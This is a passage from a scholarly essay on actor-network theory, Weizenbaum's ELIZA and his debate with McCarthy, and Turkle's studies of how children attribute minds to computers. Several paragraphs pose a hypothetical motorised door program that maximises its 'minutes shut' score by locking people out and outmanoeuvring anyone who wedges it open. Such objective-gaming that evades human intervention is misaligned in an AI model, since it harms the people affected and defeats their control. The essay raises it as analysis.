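His older argument about repair needs more revision than this. A language model can usually handle misspelled and half-finished questions, so some of the repair now happens on the machine's side. Woolgar's account of configuring also needs an addition. The makers of the Stratus could shape its users only through sockets, manuals and labels. A company that sells a language model can also train it in how to answer when someone asks whether it understands or wants anything, and those answers become part of the evidence users rely on when they judge whether it does.

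## Actor-network theory and the agency of things

Woolgar retold the usability trials from the computer's side as a joke, to expose a convention. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour made a regular method of writing about things in much the same way. Under their rule of symmetry, a sociologist describes humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary and does not decide in advance which of them can act. That vocabulary includes "goal" and "program," so actor-network theory seems a promising place to look for a machine with its own objectives.

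### The door-closer

Latour's best-known example is a mechanical door-closer. He first wrote about it in *Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together* (Johnson, 1988), which he signed as Jim Johnson of the Columbus Ohio School of Mines. He set the longer version, *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992), at a research centre in Paris, where somebody had posted a notice on the door one freezing February day: "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed." "Groom" is a French name for an automatic door-closer.

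Latour works out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Anyone entering a building without a hinged door would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again, whereas a hinge lets them give the door a gentle push. The difference in effort measures what the hinge does. Latour says the carpenter has delegated this work to the hinge. Delegation is the transfer of a task from a person to a thing, or from a thing to a person.

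The hinge makes the door easy to close, but visitors forget to close it. The centre could try to train them all, or hire a porter and train only him. But the job is dull and badly paid, and a porter who has done it well for two months may still fall asleep the next day. A hinge needs little work after a carpenter installs it, whereas an employer has to keep supervising a porter.

A strong spring does the porter's job without supervision, but it slams the door. Regular users learn to go through quickly and well apart, while visitors get bloody noses. Latour uses the term "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on people. A hydraulic piston makes the prescription milder by storing energy from each person who pushes the door and releasing it slowly. Users still have to push hard enough to open the door, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in alone, and people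 carrying furniture or parcels had trouble too. Here he cites Winner's essay on the politics of artifacts. On the day of the notice, the piston was working but the spring had failed, so visitors again had to close the door themselves, and Latour found it open when he crossed the hall.

The result of this method depends on what one imagines in the device's place. A hinge saves enormous labour compared with demolishing a wall, but very little compared with a heavy curtain. Latour acknowledged in a note that Harry Collins had pointed out dangers in such reasoning, and recommended looking for manuals, training sessions and design workshops in which people state what a device is supposed to do.

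Latour calls anything that acts an actant, and keeps the word "actor" for whatever people treat as the source of an action. The old hospital in Beaune, the town where he was born, has a sixteenth-century roasting spit with a little mechanical man on it, le Petit Bertrand, who smiles and moves his head as he turns a handle. A heavy stone, which the cook winds up, actually drives the spit. As a child Latour had watched his father wind up the machine, and he still liked to believe that Bertrand was doing the work. The stone, the cord and the cook are all actants. An actant only has to affect the outcome. It does not need to perceive anything, represent an aim or choose between actions.

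### Scripts and antiprograms

In "The De-Scription of Technical Objects," a chapter in Bijker and Law's 1992 collection, Latour's colleague Madeleine Akrich argued that designers imagine users with particular skills, tastes and motives, and then shape the device to suit them. She called the result a script because it sets out parts for people to play, as a film script does. One of her examples is a solar lighting kit that French designers made for use in Africa. They gave it wires of a fixed length and non-standard plugs so that nobody could interfere with it. A family whose room was too big for the wires could not buy longer ones at a shop.

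Real users do not always act as designers intend. Latour describes a contest with engineers over his seat belt. The engineers' program of action was that the driver of a moving car wears a belt. They could link the belt to the ignition through a sensor, so that the car would not start until he had fastened it. His antiprogram, meaning a course of action that defeats the program, was to have a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers then designed a belt that straps the driver in when he shuts the door, which he could avoid only by driving with the door open.

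In Berlin, Latour came across a type of key designed for tenants who forget to lock the front door behind them. It has a bit at each end. A tenant can unlock the door with one end but can't pull the key back out. She has to push it through the lock to the other side, go in, close the door and turn the key again, which locks the door and releases the key. The locksmiths could not get tenants to obey a notice, so they designed the lock to hold the key until the tenant locks the door. This fails if someone turns the bolt while the door is open, because the bolt then stops the door from closing.

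Latour's use of "program of action" varies somewhat. In 1992 it meant the written instructions that an analyst could substitute for a device. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (Latour, 1999) defines it as the goals, steps and intentions that an agent can describe in a story. FutureLearn's online introduction to his ideas says he applies the term to both human intentions and the functions of artifacts. By the 1992 definition, the Berlin key has a program, since "relock the door behind you" fairly describes what it makes tenants do. But the key contains neither that sentence nor a representation of a locked door. It has a designed function, and observers can ascribe a goal to it, but the goal was represented in the locksmiths' minds, not in the key.

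### The citizen and the gun

Latour went furthest in attributing goals to things in *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994), a published set of lectures. The 1999 text is a revised version. He started from two American slogans: gun control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. On the first view, carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a killer, while on the second, the gun makes a killer more efficient but does not change his intentions.

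Latour imagines an angry citizen who picks up a gun because he is too weak to take revenge without it. The citizen may keep his original goal and use the gun as just a tool, or the gun's function may replace that goal. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which the citizen and the gun together pursue a new goal that matches neither original one. For example, the citizen only wanted to injure someone, but now that he is holding a gun he wants to kill. Latour calls this change translation. He says the gun changes too, because a gun aimed at a screaming person is no longer the gun that lay in a drawer.

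Latour's gun example does not quite fit, because guns are made for killing and the outcome seems to be just the gun's function. A better case would be a man who picks up a gun to frighten his neighbour and ends up holding the family hostage, since neither he nor the gun's makers had a siege in mind. Even then, only the man wants anything. Latour allows that nonhuman agents have goals, but adds in brackets that engineers prefer to call them functions. In another of his examples, the speed bump, the goals are again a person's. As FutureLearn explains it, the bump changes a driver's goal from not endangering people to not damaging the car's suspension.

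So Latour gives things a share in goals without giving them minds. His claim that a gun can help bring about an intention nobody had before can be tested. In 1967 the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage reported that angry students gave another person more electric shocks when a rifle and a revolver were lying nearby. Later experiments did not always reproduce the result.

Latour also argued that actions belong to combinations of entities. When a chimpanzee gets a banana with a stick, the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. If the stick is too blunt, the chimpanzee has to find a way to sharpen it, and Latour notes that the original goal may get lost in a long series of such detours. The father in Newell and Simon's example makes a similar detour when he telephones a repair shop so that he can take his son to nursery school. Unlike a gun or a speed bump, however, Newell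 and Simon's program could work out detours for itself.

### Actants and agents that choose

The agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it needs at least two actions to compare, which a door spring does not have. Suppose the research centre replaces the spring with a motor and a planning program, and scores the program by the number of minutes the door is shut in a ten-hour day. If 500 people go through and each keeps the door open for six seconds, the door is shut for 550 of the 600 minutes, and the program can raise its score to 600 by locking everyone out.

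Latour remarked that locking a door turns it back into a wall, and he joked that a slamming spring obviously "prefers the wall version of the door." For a spring this is only a figure of speech, because it pushes the same way whatever the consequences. For the motorised door it would accurately describe how the program ranks two outcomes. If someone wedges the door open, the spring keeps pushing against the wedge, while the program might wait until the person with the wedge has gone home, or lock the door before she arrives.

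Latour compared studying a mechanism on its own with watching half of a tennis court, where the strokes make no sense because the viewer can't see what they are answering. In the seat belt contest, people act on both sides. A driver disconnects a sensor, and the engineers find out and respond with a new belt. A planning program, by contrast, can respond to some moves itself, including ones its engineers never expected.

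Actor-network theory is compatible with this claim. Symmetry is a rule about vocabulary and does not imply that all actants have the same abilities. Latour wrote that he did not try to assign any competence permanently to humans or to nonhumans, and wanted to follow how people and things come to divide competences between them. Choosing between actions could be one more competence that engineers delegate. But the theory gives no special reason to look for this competence, even though it accounts for almost all the added danger of the motorised door over a hinge.

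Latour dismissed fears of machines that escape control. He called the autonomous thrust of technology a worn-out commonplace and blamed it on moralists who had never noticed how many people it takes to keep a machine running. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* he treated a technological destiny that nobody can master as a myth, the mirror image of the myth of the neutral tool. He therefore supports the common claim that these critics saw no danger in a machine's own objectives. Machines' dependence on people is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology can run without them, but it does not answer Wiener, because a motorised door can keep locking people out even if a caretaker oils it every week.

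The door-closer story also applies to today's AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Latour thought that delegating a task to a machine meant turning words into some other material. Tired of shouting at his son not to sit in the middle of the back seat, he spent 200 francs and five minutes installing a padded steel bar for the boy to hold, and stopped shouting. Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent mostly still gives instructions in words, and the agent may follow them for two months and then do something else. In that respect it is more like the porter than the hinge or the steel bar, and an employer who installs it and leaves it unsupervised has confused the two kinds of delegation.

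### Who speaks for the scallops

Callon's 1986 study is about three marine biologists who wanted to restore the dwindling scallop population of Saint-Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. In Japan, they had seen scallop larvae attach to collectors in the water, where the young could grow in safety. Their plan depended on larvae in the bay doing the same, and on local fishermen leaving the young scallops alone until there were enough of them. Callon described the biologists as negotiating with both the larvae and the fishermen. They adjusted the collectors to suit the larvae and held meetings with the fishermen's representatives. Larvae attached in the early trials, but hardly any did in later ones. One Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the scallops the biologists had been protecting. Callon treated both setbacks as cases in which a few, the larvae in the early trials and the fishermen's representatives,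 had seemed to speak for the rest, but the rest did not follow.

Lancaster University's *ANT Resource* (2000), an annotated bibliography, lists this paper among the most discussed in actor-network theory. The paper's best-known critics are the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley. In *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992), they compared their colleagues to players of a game in which the last to run across the road in front of the traffic wins, because each new school tried to be more radical than the one before. They thought symmetry had produced the opposite of a radical result.

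Collins and Yearley argued that Callon needed to know what the larvae had done. A sociologist of science would normally study how the biologists came to agree on whether the larvae had attached themselves, and leave the study of the larvae to the biologists. Once Callon counted the larvae as actors, he had to report their behaviour himself. He was not a marine biologist, so he could only do amateur biology or repeat what the biologists told him. Either way, he was giving scientists back the authority over nature that sociologists had spent years examining. Collins and Yearley preferred to keep humans in a separate category, as the beings who use language.

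Latour and Callon replied in the same volume, *Science as Practice and Culture* (Pickering, 1992). *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (Latour and Callon, 1992) responds to the accusation that they were bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They argued that their critics could imagine only two explanations, nature and society, and so saw any activity credited to a scallop as a concession to nature. Latour and Callon wanted to explain how people come to sort the world into nature and society. In their view, scientists do speak for scallops, but other people can challenge them, and an analyst can follow these challenges without taking the scientists' word for anything.

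This reply works while a dispute is open, since the analyst can then report what each side says about the larvae. It works less well for the end of Callon's story, which makes little sense unless the larvae really did stop attaching themselves. Collins and Yearley were right that he relied on the biologists for that, but an analyst can rely on experts for a fact without surrendering to their authority, particularly if someone else can count the larvae. Collins and Yearley's own approach has a worse difficulty with machines. An analyst who studied only how the engineers of the motorised door came to agree about its goal would have no opinion on whether it was going to lock her out. Collins and Yearley's criticism does give her a reason to check the engineers' account, since the engineers may have a commercial interest in the door.

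### Intention and judgment

Andrew Pickering, who edited the volume, took a position between the two sides in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). He agreed that material things act, in the sense that they do things in laboratories that no scientist expected or wanted, but he attributed intentions only to people. He argued that scientists, unlike quarks, microbes and machine tools, work toward states of affairs that do not exist yet.

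One of Pickering's cases is the bubble chamber, a device that makes particle tracks visible, which the physicist Donald Glaser invented in the early 1950s. Glaser hoped to study cosmic rays with it in a small laboratory of his own. He could not get the chamber to respond in time to a ray that had already passed through, so he took it to a particle accelerator and joined the large-scale physics he had been trying to avoid. The equipment altered Glaser's goal, much as the gun altered the citizen's, and Pickering could explain this without giving the equipment a goal.

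That makes Pickering's account clearer than Latour's for bubble chambers and door-closers. It is less clear how to classify a planning program such as STRIPS under his account, because STRIPS also worked toward situations that did not yet exist. Searle would not call this an intention, but it meets the description Pickering used to distinguish scientists from microbes.

In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), Langdon Winner complained that the new sociologists of technology, Latour and Callon among them, took no position on whether the technologies they studied were good or bad, and offered no basis for opposing one. He also argued that they tended to study the groups with enough power to take part in a design, and so left out people whom nobody had consulted.

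Leigh Star, who had edited the journal issue containing Latour's 1988 essay, made a similar criticism, though her own work was much closer to the theory. Lancaster University summarises her 1991 essay on being allergic to onions as a response to studies of the strategies of the powerful. A hamburger chain that served everyone else at once made her wait so long for a burger without onions that she gave up and scraped them off herself. The chain's standard suited most customers but left her with extra work each time.

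The door-closer essay shows that these complaints are partly fair. Latour did notice that his grandmother could not open the door, and someone campaigning for better doors would need a list of a device's prescriptions. But he had no way of weighing her difficulty against the heating bill. He wrote that the piston did its job well if one agreed to ignore the few people it discriminated against, then moved on to the notice about the strike. His tone is ironic, but he never says whether the centre should have changed the door.

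### Responsibility in a network

Latour concluded from the gun example that the actants must share responsibility for an action. This is more plausible if "responsible" means only that each of them contributed, as when a faulty wire is responsible for a fire, than if it means that each is to blame. A gun can't apologise, pay damages or learn to behave better, so if a court assigned it part of the blame for a killing, nobody would bear that part.

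Attributing an action to a whole network can also give everyone in it an excuse, as Winner had observed of the My Lai massacre. Lieutenant Calley and his superiors could have used the vocabulary of actants to state their excuses in more technical terms.

But tracing a network can also reveal people who would otherwise have escaped attention. Latour recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators went back through tens of thousands of pages of NASA's drafts and orders and could see who had made decisions that went unnoticed while the shuttle worked. He similarly redescribes the gun as something the gun lobby puts into the hands of unsuspecting children, which extends responsibility to other people without excusing the gunman.

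Latour's own terms distinguish these questions. He calls crediting an effect to one part of an arrangement "ascription," and treats it as a further decision that people make after the parts have produced the effect. On this view, a description of the network does not settle who should answer for the result. An investigator could trace the motorised door's behaviour to its program, the program's score and the manager who chose to count minutes, and could reasonably ascribe all of it to the manager. Even if the centre then dismissed him, the door would stay locked until somebody changed the score.

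## Weizenbaum on judgment, calculation and programs no one understands

To change the motorised door's score, a person has to find it in the program and know what else the change will affect. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that institutions were coming to depend on programs that nobody understood well enough to change in this way. He also argued that some tasks should stay with people however well a program performs them. He wrote the book partly because people had misunderstood ELIZA, even though the program was simple enough for anyone to understand.

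### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) compared his program ELIZA to a foreigner with a good ear but very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days," understands only "I am," and politely asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

Another of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me." The program read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a list of keywords, one of which was "you." Each keyword came with patterns to try. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, divides this sentence into "it seems that," "you," "hate" and "me." The pattern's rule for building a reply was WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, where 3 stands for the third part, so the program typed "What makes you think I hate you." By the same rule, "It seems that you refrigerate me" would have produced "What makes you think I refrigerate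 you."

If a pattern did not fit the sentence, the program tried the next, ending with one that fitted any sentence containing the keyword. Keywords had ranks, and "everybody" ranked above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program could ask who. When it found no keyword, it typed a neutral remark or returned to something from earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types "Bullies," and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned twelve remarks before. The question looks like a therapist's insight, but the program asked it because it found no keyword in "Bullies."

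The keywords and rules made up a script, which Weizenbaum kept separate from the program so that other people could write their own scripts. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption.

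### What the original program shows

ELIZA's original code was missing for decades. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, a historian of the program, and an MIT archivist found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it running in December 2024 on an emulation of the 1960s computer. Given the published script, it reproduced the published conversation in all but two places.

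The printout shows that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in a language called MAD, with his own functions for handling lists, and not in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, as is commonly believed. Bernie Cosell, a programmer in nearby Cambridge, wrote a Lisp copy soon after the 1966 article, and that copy spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. The printout also contains a complete teaching mode, which the article barely mentions. By typing a plus sign, a user could add rules, replace them, change their rank and save the result. ELIZA could therefore improve only when someone typed in changes, whereas Samuel's checkers program adjusted itself.

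Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine types, not a conversational program for its own sake. The 1966 article proposes such experiments, including making the program gradually worse to find when people stop believing in it, and a draft outline in the archive describes more. These proposals are good evidence of what interested Weizenbaum, though he never carried out the experiments.

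Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to fool people, which changes the familiar story of an innocent inventor surprised by his users. In a 1962 article about a program for a board game, he had already written that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time." He opens the ELIZA article by promising to strip the program of its magic. But he did not expect it to affect people as strongly as it did. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that he was startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted to talk to the program in private, some believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, and therapists suggested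 using such programs for treatment. The therapists' suggestion became the main issue in the dispute over his book.

### The argument about what computers ought to do

The central argument of the book has five steps:

1. Nobody can set a limit in advance on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. A computer acquires its knowledge through experience of the world that must differ from a human being's.
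3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.
4. In those affairs, nobody should have to accept a decision that rests on such alien grounds.
5. People therefore ought not to give computers the task of making those decisions.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) restates the first three steps himself, with page numbers. The other two come from a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes. Weizenbaum grants there that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that they can also flip coins. They may sometimes decide correctly, he says, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept."

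Suppose a judge tosses a coin to decide on parole, and the prisoner she releases never offends again. The decision has turned out well, but the prisoner's victim can still complain that nothing about the case went into it. A program that has compared thousands of parole cases is harder to object to, because it decides on grounds that bear on the case. Weizenbaum objected to it because it calculates and does not judge. He took the contrast from Hannah Arendt, who had written that the makers of American policy prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated." He thought that judging another person draws on the experience of living as a person.

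Weizenbaum's conclusion is about what people should do. Harry Collins, who also reasoned from socialisation, concluded that machines would fail at certain things, so a machine that succeeded at them could prove him wrong. A program that sentenced offenders as well as the best judges would not refute Weizenbaum's conclusion, but the conclusion would then depend more on the fourth step of his argument, a moral claim that no test of a program can settle.

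Bruce Buchanan, who helped build MYCIN, questioned that claim in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He took the book's basic premise to be that it is wrong to treat anyone as less than a whole person, and objected that people sometimes want to be treated that way. Election officials, for example, should count each voter as an anonymous unit. The principle therefore needs to specify when being treated as a whole person matters, which it more plausibly does in a parole hearing than in an election.

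Weizenbaum did offer some criteria. He opposed any project that would put a computer in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love," and he advised giving up projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Buchanan replied that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. That is a fair criticism of the second criterion, at least if one ignores the word "irreversible." The first criterion is clearer and explains the examples better, since a program that replaces a psychiatrist takes over a relationship between two people, while one that sorts cheques does not.

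### Programs that nobody understands

The book's ninth chapter is about programs that the people who work with them no longer understand. A programmer corrects a fault with a patch, a colleague adds another years later to repair what the first one broke, and the original programmers move to other jobs. The institution keeps using the program because it no longer has another way of doing the work.

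Suppose a benefits office uses a program of this kind and it turns down a claim. Neither the clerk nor her supervisor can explain the refusal, and the programmer is afraid to change that part of the code. In a 1972 essay quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that no human being was any longer responsible for "what the machine says," which left people with no basis for challenging it.

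The restoration of ELIZA shows that even a small program can be hard to understand. The program and its supporting code are about 2,600 lines long, mostly without comments. Lane and colleagues included the programmer who wrote the most accurate modern copy and a specialist in Weizenbaum's list-processing functions, yet they could not tell from reading the printout whether the program worked. Once it was running, they found that a number in the user's sentence, as in "you are 999 today," makes it crash. They were working sixty years later without the author, which is harder than maintaining a program in daily use. But Weizenbaum had published a general account of how ELIZA worked and a complete script, which is more documentation than most programmers provide for a payroll system.

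In the MIT master's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) quotes Weizenbaum as saying that people can understand even huge systems if these are models of "very robust theories." A program that calculates a satellite's orbit may be enormous, but engineers can use physics to work out what it should produce and to help trace errors. The benefits office has no comparable theory of who deserves help.

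Wiener had warned that people may understand a machine too late and that they may give it the wrong purpose. Weizenbaum's argument about incomprehensible programs depends only on the first warning. The claimant cannot challenge the refusal even if the program's purpose is exactly what the legislature intended. If the purpose is wrong, and the program has been keeping payments as low as it can, the office is also unlikely to find out. Weizenbaum's chapter helps explain why nobody would notice in time if Winner's incomprehensible program developed its lethal edge, but not why it would develop one.

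This danger still lies in the machine as well as in the intentions of the people around it. A conscientious new manager at the benefits office would understand the program no better than her predecessor did. She would have to get somebody to rewrite it, or stop treating its output as final.

Computer scientists and their allies disagreed about how much understanding was necessary. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had helped to start DENDRAL, was willing to do without much of it. In *Weizenbaum book*, a review he had sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) argued that some problems were too complex for programs that people write out in full detail. He wanted programs to grow from a starting design, and he thought people should trust the result only after experience had confirmed it, as they would with an experiment. That is sensible for a program such as MYCIN, because specialists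 could compare its prescriptions with their own. It is less useful for the benefits program, because an office that wrongly turns people away may never hear what happened to them, and it is no use for the war machine that worried Wiener.

Buchanan thought that a competent manager knows the basis of a program's decisions and is ready to override them, and that a program is less dangerous if people can question it about its assumptions and methods. MYCIN's WHY command only partly addressed Weizenbaum's complaint, because it showed the rule in use but not the reasons for the rule.

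In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) of MIT's AI laboratory was more worried about responsibility. He noted that computers are far more capable of "independent and unanticipated action" than other machines, and insisted that a human is responsible for whatever a machine does until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. But he thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone would produce an intelligent program without a deep theory of intelligence. Language models are evidence against this, because their makers train them on enormous amounts of text and then have to investigate how they arrive at their answers.

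### McCarthy and the machine therapist

In the spring of 1976, John McCarthy, who would defend ascribing beliefs to thermostats three years later, circulated a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum answered on 16 April, and McCarthy replied two days later. They were partly quarrelling over tactics. McCarthy had linked the book to the politics of the new left and to struggles over appointments at MIT, which Weizenbaum called indecent. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) agreed to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could put it more clearly. His review had also attributed five main points to the book, and Weizenbaum addressed them one by one.

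| McCarthy's reading of the book | Weizenbaum's answer | McCarthy's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans | He set no bound on their intelligence, but it must be alien to some human affairs | People who are deaf and blind can form much the same view of the world as others |
| There are tasks that computers should not do | Yes, and psychotherapy is one | Work on a computer therapist is premature, but not obscene |
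| Science has led people to a wrong view of life | Any system of thought impoverishes life when people accept no other | He offered to debate whether science had become a "slow-acting poison" |
| Science is not the main source of knowledge | People do not rely on science to know who their children are | He had misstated this; science is the main reliable source of *general* knowledge |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | Some colleagues hold dangerous views, and people should discuss them; the Defense Department is bad on the whole | He would stop defending the department if Weizenbaum stopped attacking it |

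Both men thought that patients sometimes need psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine providing it if the machine cured them. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the front of the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lose by it. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects, and he gave surgeons as a comparison. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years viewing patients as things to cut and sew and end up viewing everyone that way, including themselves.

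McCarthy preferred to say that such an operation does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. He and Weizenbaum therefore differed about the operation only over whether to call it a cure. They still had to settle whether a computer therapist would do comparable damage, and McCarthy proposed to debate whether it was immoral even to try one under medicine's usual precautions for testing benefits and side effects.

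McCarthy's question was a good one, because Weizenbaum had made a claim about what happens to patients without citing any. Researchers could ask patients how they saw themselves before and after treatment by a program, and compare their answers with those of human therapists' patients. But a trial that recorded only whether depression lifted would miss the harm Weizenbaum described. He also believed that machine therapy would change a whole culture's idea of what a human being is, and no trial on individual patients could detect that.

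McCarthy uses the example of deaf and blind people to challenge the second and third steps of the argument. The example shows that someone can understand human affairs without the usual senses, but not that a computer could, because a deaf and blind child still has a body and grows up among people who look after her. Collins later used his case of Madeleine in much the same way. Both examples make it hard to say how different an experience has to be before the resulting intelligence is alien, and Weizenbaum doesn't say in his answer to McCarthy.

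Other critics accepted more of this part of the argument. Lederberg thought the book's one persuasive core was its claim that compassion and judgment need "the life-long experience of having been human," and dismissed much of the rest as obscurantism. Kuipers expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, and thought it would make a computer unsuitable as a psychiatrist or a judge. He called this a technical judgment, not a moral one, so he would have to withdraw his objection if the gulf ever narrowed, whereas Weizenbaum thought it could never close.

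Buchanan recommended as more constructive Wiener's advice in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to give to man the things that are man's and to the computer the things that are the computer's. Weizenbaum could have fully agreed with this advice, and his book is about which things belong to people and which to computers.

### Weizenbaum in the 1980s

In October 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. In the book, the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to match Japan's computer project. They also looked forward to a robot that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their stories, and said the best thing about it was that it listens. Weizenbaum replied that such a robot would be "programmed to lie to them systematically." He also asked what was wrong with doctors and teachers, or with their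 working conditions, if people preferred computers to them. In an open letter to the Review, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing," after the Spanish inquisitor.

They had also imagined an electronic newspaper that would watch its readers, learn what made them laugh or "steam," and supply the names of groups for or against whatever angered them. Weizenbaum saw that the police might want the same information, and complained that household devices would determine which groups people should hate. He thought this would happen because people would trade the right to determine their own values for convenience and entertainment. His complaint comes close to describing a machine with a harmful objective, since a newspaper that was scored by reading time might well learn to keep its readers angry, but he did not mention such a score.

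He was firmer about people's responsibility in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper. He called the computer a fundamentally conservative force because it let institutions avoid changes they would otherwise have had to make. His example was the cheque-processing system he had helped to design for the Bank of America. Without it, he thought, the growing number of cheques might have forced the banks to decentralise, though they might also just have hired more clerks. He admitted that such questions had never occurred to him at the time, because the technical problems were too much fun.

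Weizenbaum rejected the idea that science and technology follow their own logic, calling it a "profoundly false" rationalisation that let people say someone else would do the work if they refused. He was equally impatient with colleagues who described their inventions as neutral tools whose uses nobody could predict. He said it was perfectly obvious that, in their society, the armed forces would be the first to adopt something like a computer. His greatest fear was that the students around him would not live to be as old as he was.

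Weizenbaum could hold this view and still believe that some programs were beyond anyone's understanding, because people had chosen to install those programs and chose every day to obey them. But the longer an institution depends on such a program, the less one employee will achieve by refusing to obey it.

McCarthy had not changed his mind either. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) set no limit on what a program might learn about human beings by scientific experiment. It might come to know more about people than they know about themselves, just as people know more about viruses, dogs and apes than these know about themselves. The comparison does little to answer Weizenbaum, who had never denied that a machine could know a great deal. A machine with such knowledge could still make decisions for people that they might object to.

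McCarthy also expected that harsh experience would correct anyone who trusted an expert system too much. So far, he wrote, such trust had done less harm than trust in the seals of rocket boosters, which had failed on the space shuttle Challenger that January. But everyone could see that the shuttle had exploded, while a benefits office's wrongful refusal of a claim can go unnoticed because it is filed with all the other refusals.

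## Turkle's evocative object and the psychology of attributing minds

Weizenbaum feared that people who confided in machines would come to see themselves as machines, but he had not interviewed any of these people. Sherry Turkle, who had never touched a computer before she joined the MIT faculty in 1976, spent six years interviewing them. She noticed at once that her colleagues described programs in psychological terms. The programmers of a faulty chess program explained that it wanted to advance its king when it felt threatened, and that it "confuses value and power." Her colleagues also described themselves in computing terms. One computer scientist refused to let anyone interrupt him at dinner because he needed to clear his buffer.

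### How Turkle worked

In *The Second Self*, Turkle (1984) draws on interviews with more than 400 people across the United States, about half of them children. She worked like an anthropologist, spending time in classrooms, computer clubs and laboratories, and checking people's accounts against one another and against what they did. She also interviewed people as a clinician would, and gave some of the children personality tests.

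For her chapter on hackers, Turkle interviewed 27 people and exchanged email with hundreds more. For the chapter on AI, she observed MIT's AI laboratory for several years and interviewed 24 researchers, most of them at MIT. She chose adults who were unusually absorbed in computers because she wanted to see strong reactions clearly. The book is therefore good evidence of how people can relate to computers, but not of how common those relationships are. Turkle said she was not trying to describe an average relationship.

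Turkle studied 88 of the children, aged four to fourteen, more systematically. She asked them to draw things that were alive and not alive, and to sort pictures of things such as a dog, a cloud, an alarm clock and Superman into the same two groups. She also watched them play with dolls, trucks and electronic toys that had just come on the market. Sixty-three of the 88 had never used a computer or a computer toy before.

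### Alive because it cheats

One of the toys, Merlin, played tic-tac-toe. It usually played perfectly, but its makers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes, so a child could win with a trick that failed the next time. When this happened to seven-year-old Robert on a beach, he called Merlin a cheating machine, said "if you cheat you're alive," and threw it into the sand. Greg, eight, thought Merlin cheated without knowing it. Jenny, six, told him this was impossible because "knowing is part of cheating."

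The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had asked children in the 1920s which things were alive, and concluded that they decided mainly by movement. A six-year-old may count a rolling stone, a river and a bicycle as alive because they all move. By eight, the child has noticed that something else pushes the stone and the bicycle, but may still think the river moves by itself. The child doesn't limit "alive" to plants and animals until eleven or twelve.

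The children Turkle studied also discussed whether ordinary objects were alive. For these objects, 68 percent of the children gave physical reasons, such as movement or a kettle's boiling, and 11 percent gave psychological ones. For computers and computer toys, 17 percent gave physical reasons and 67 percent gave psychological ones. Children disagreed about whether the computer toy Merlin was alive, but both sides gave psychological reasons. Some said it was alive because it was smart, and others said it was not because it didn't know what it was doing.

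Psychological reasons were more common among children over eight (78 percent) than among younger ones (62 percent), so children did not outgrow them as they outgrew calling rivers alive. These reasons were also more common among the 25 children who had used computers or computer toys before (92 percent) than among the newcomers (57 percent), so novelty does not fully explain them. The comparison by experience is imperfect, though, because some of the experienced children came from schools where everybody talked about the computers in this way, and they may have picked up the talk there.

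Another difficulty is that most of the toys sat still, so a child could hardly argue that they were alive because they moved. Big Trak, a programmable toy tank, is a better test because it drove around. The two boys Turkle quotes about it, aged five and eight, were impressed that it remembered their instructions. That fits her account, but it is evidence from only two children.

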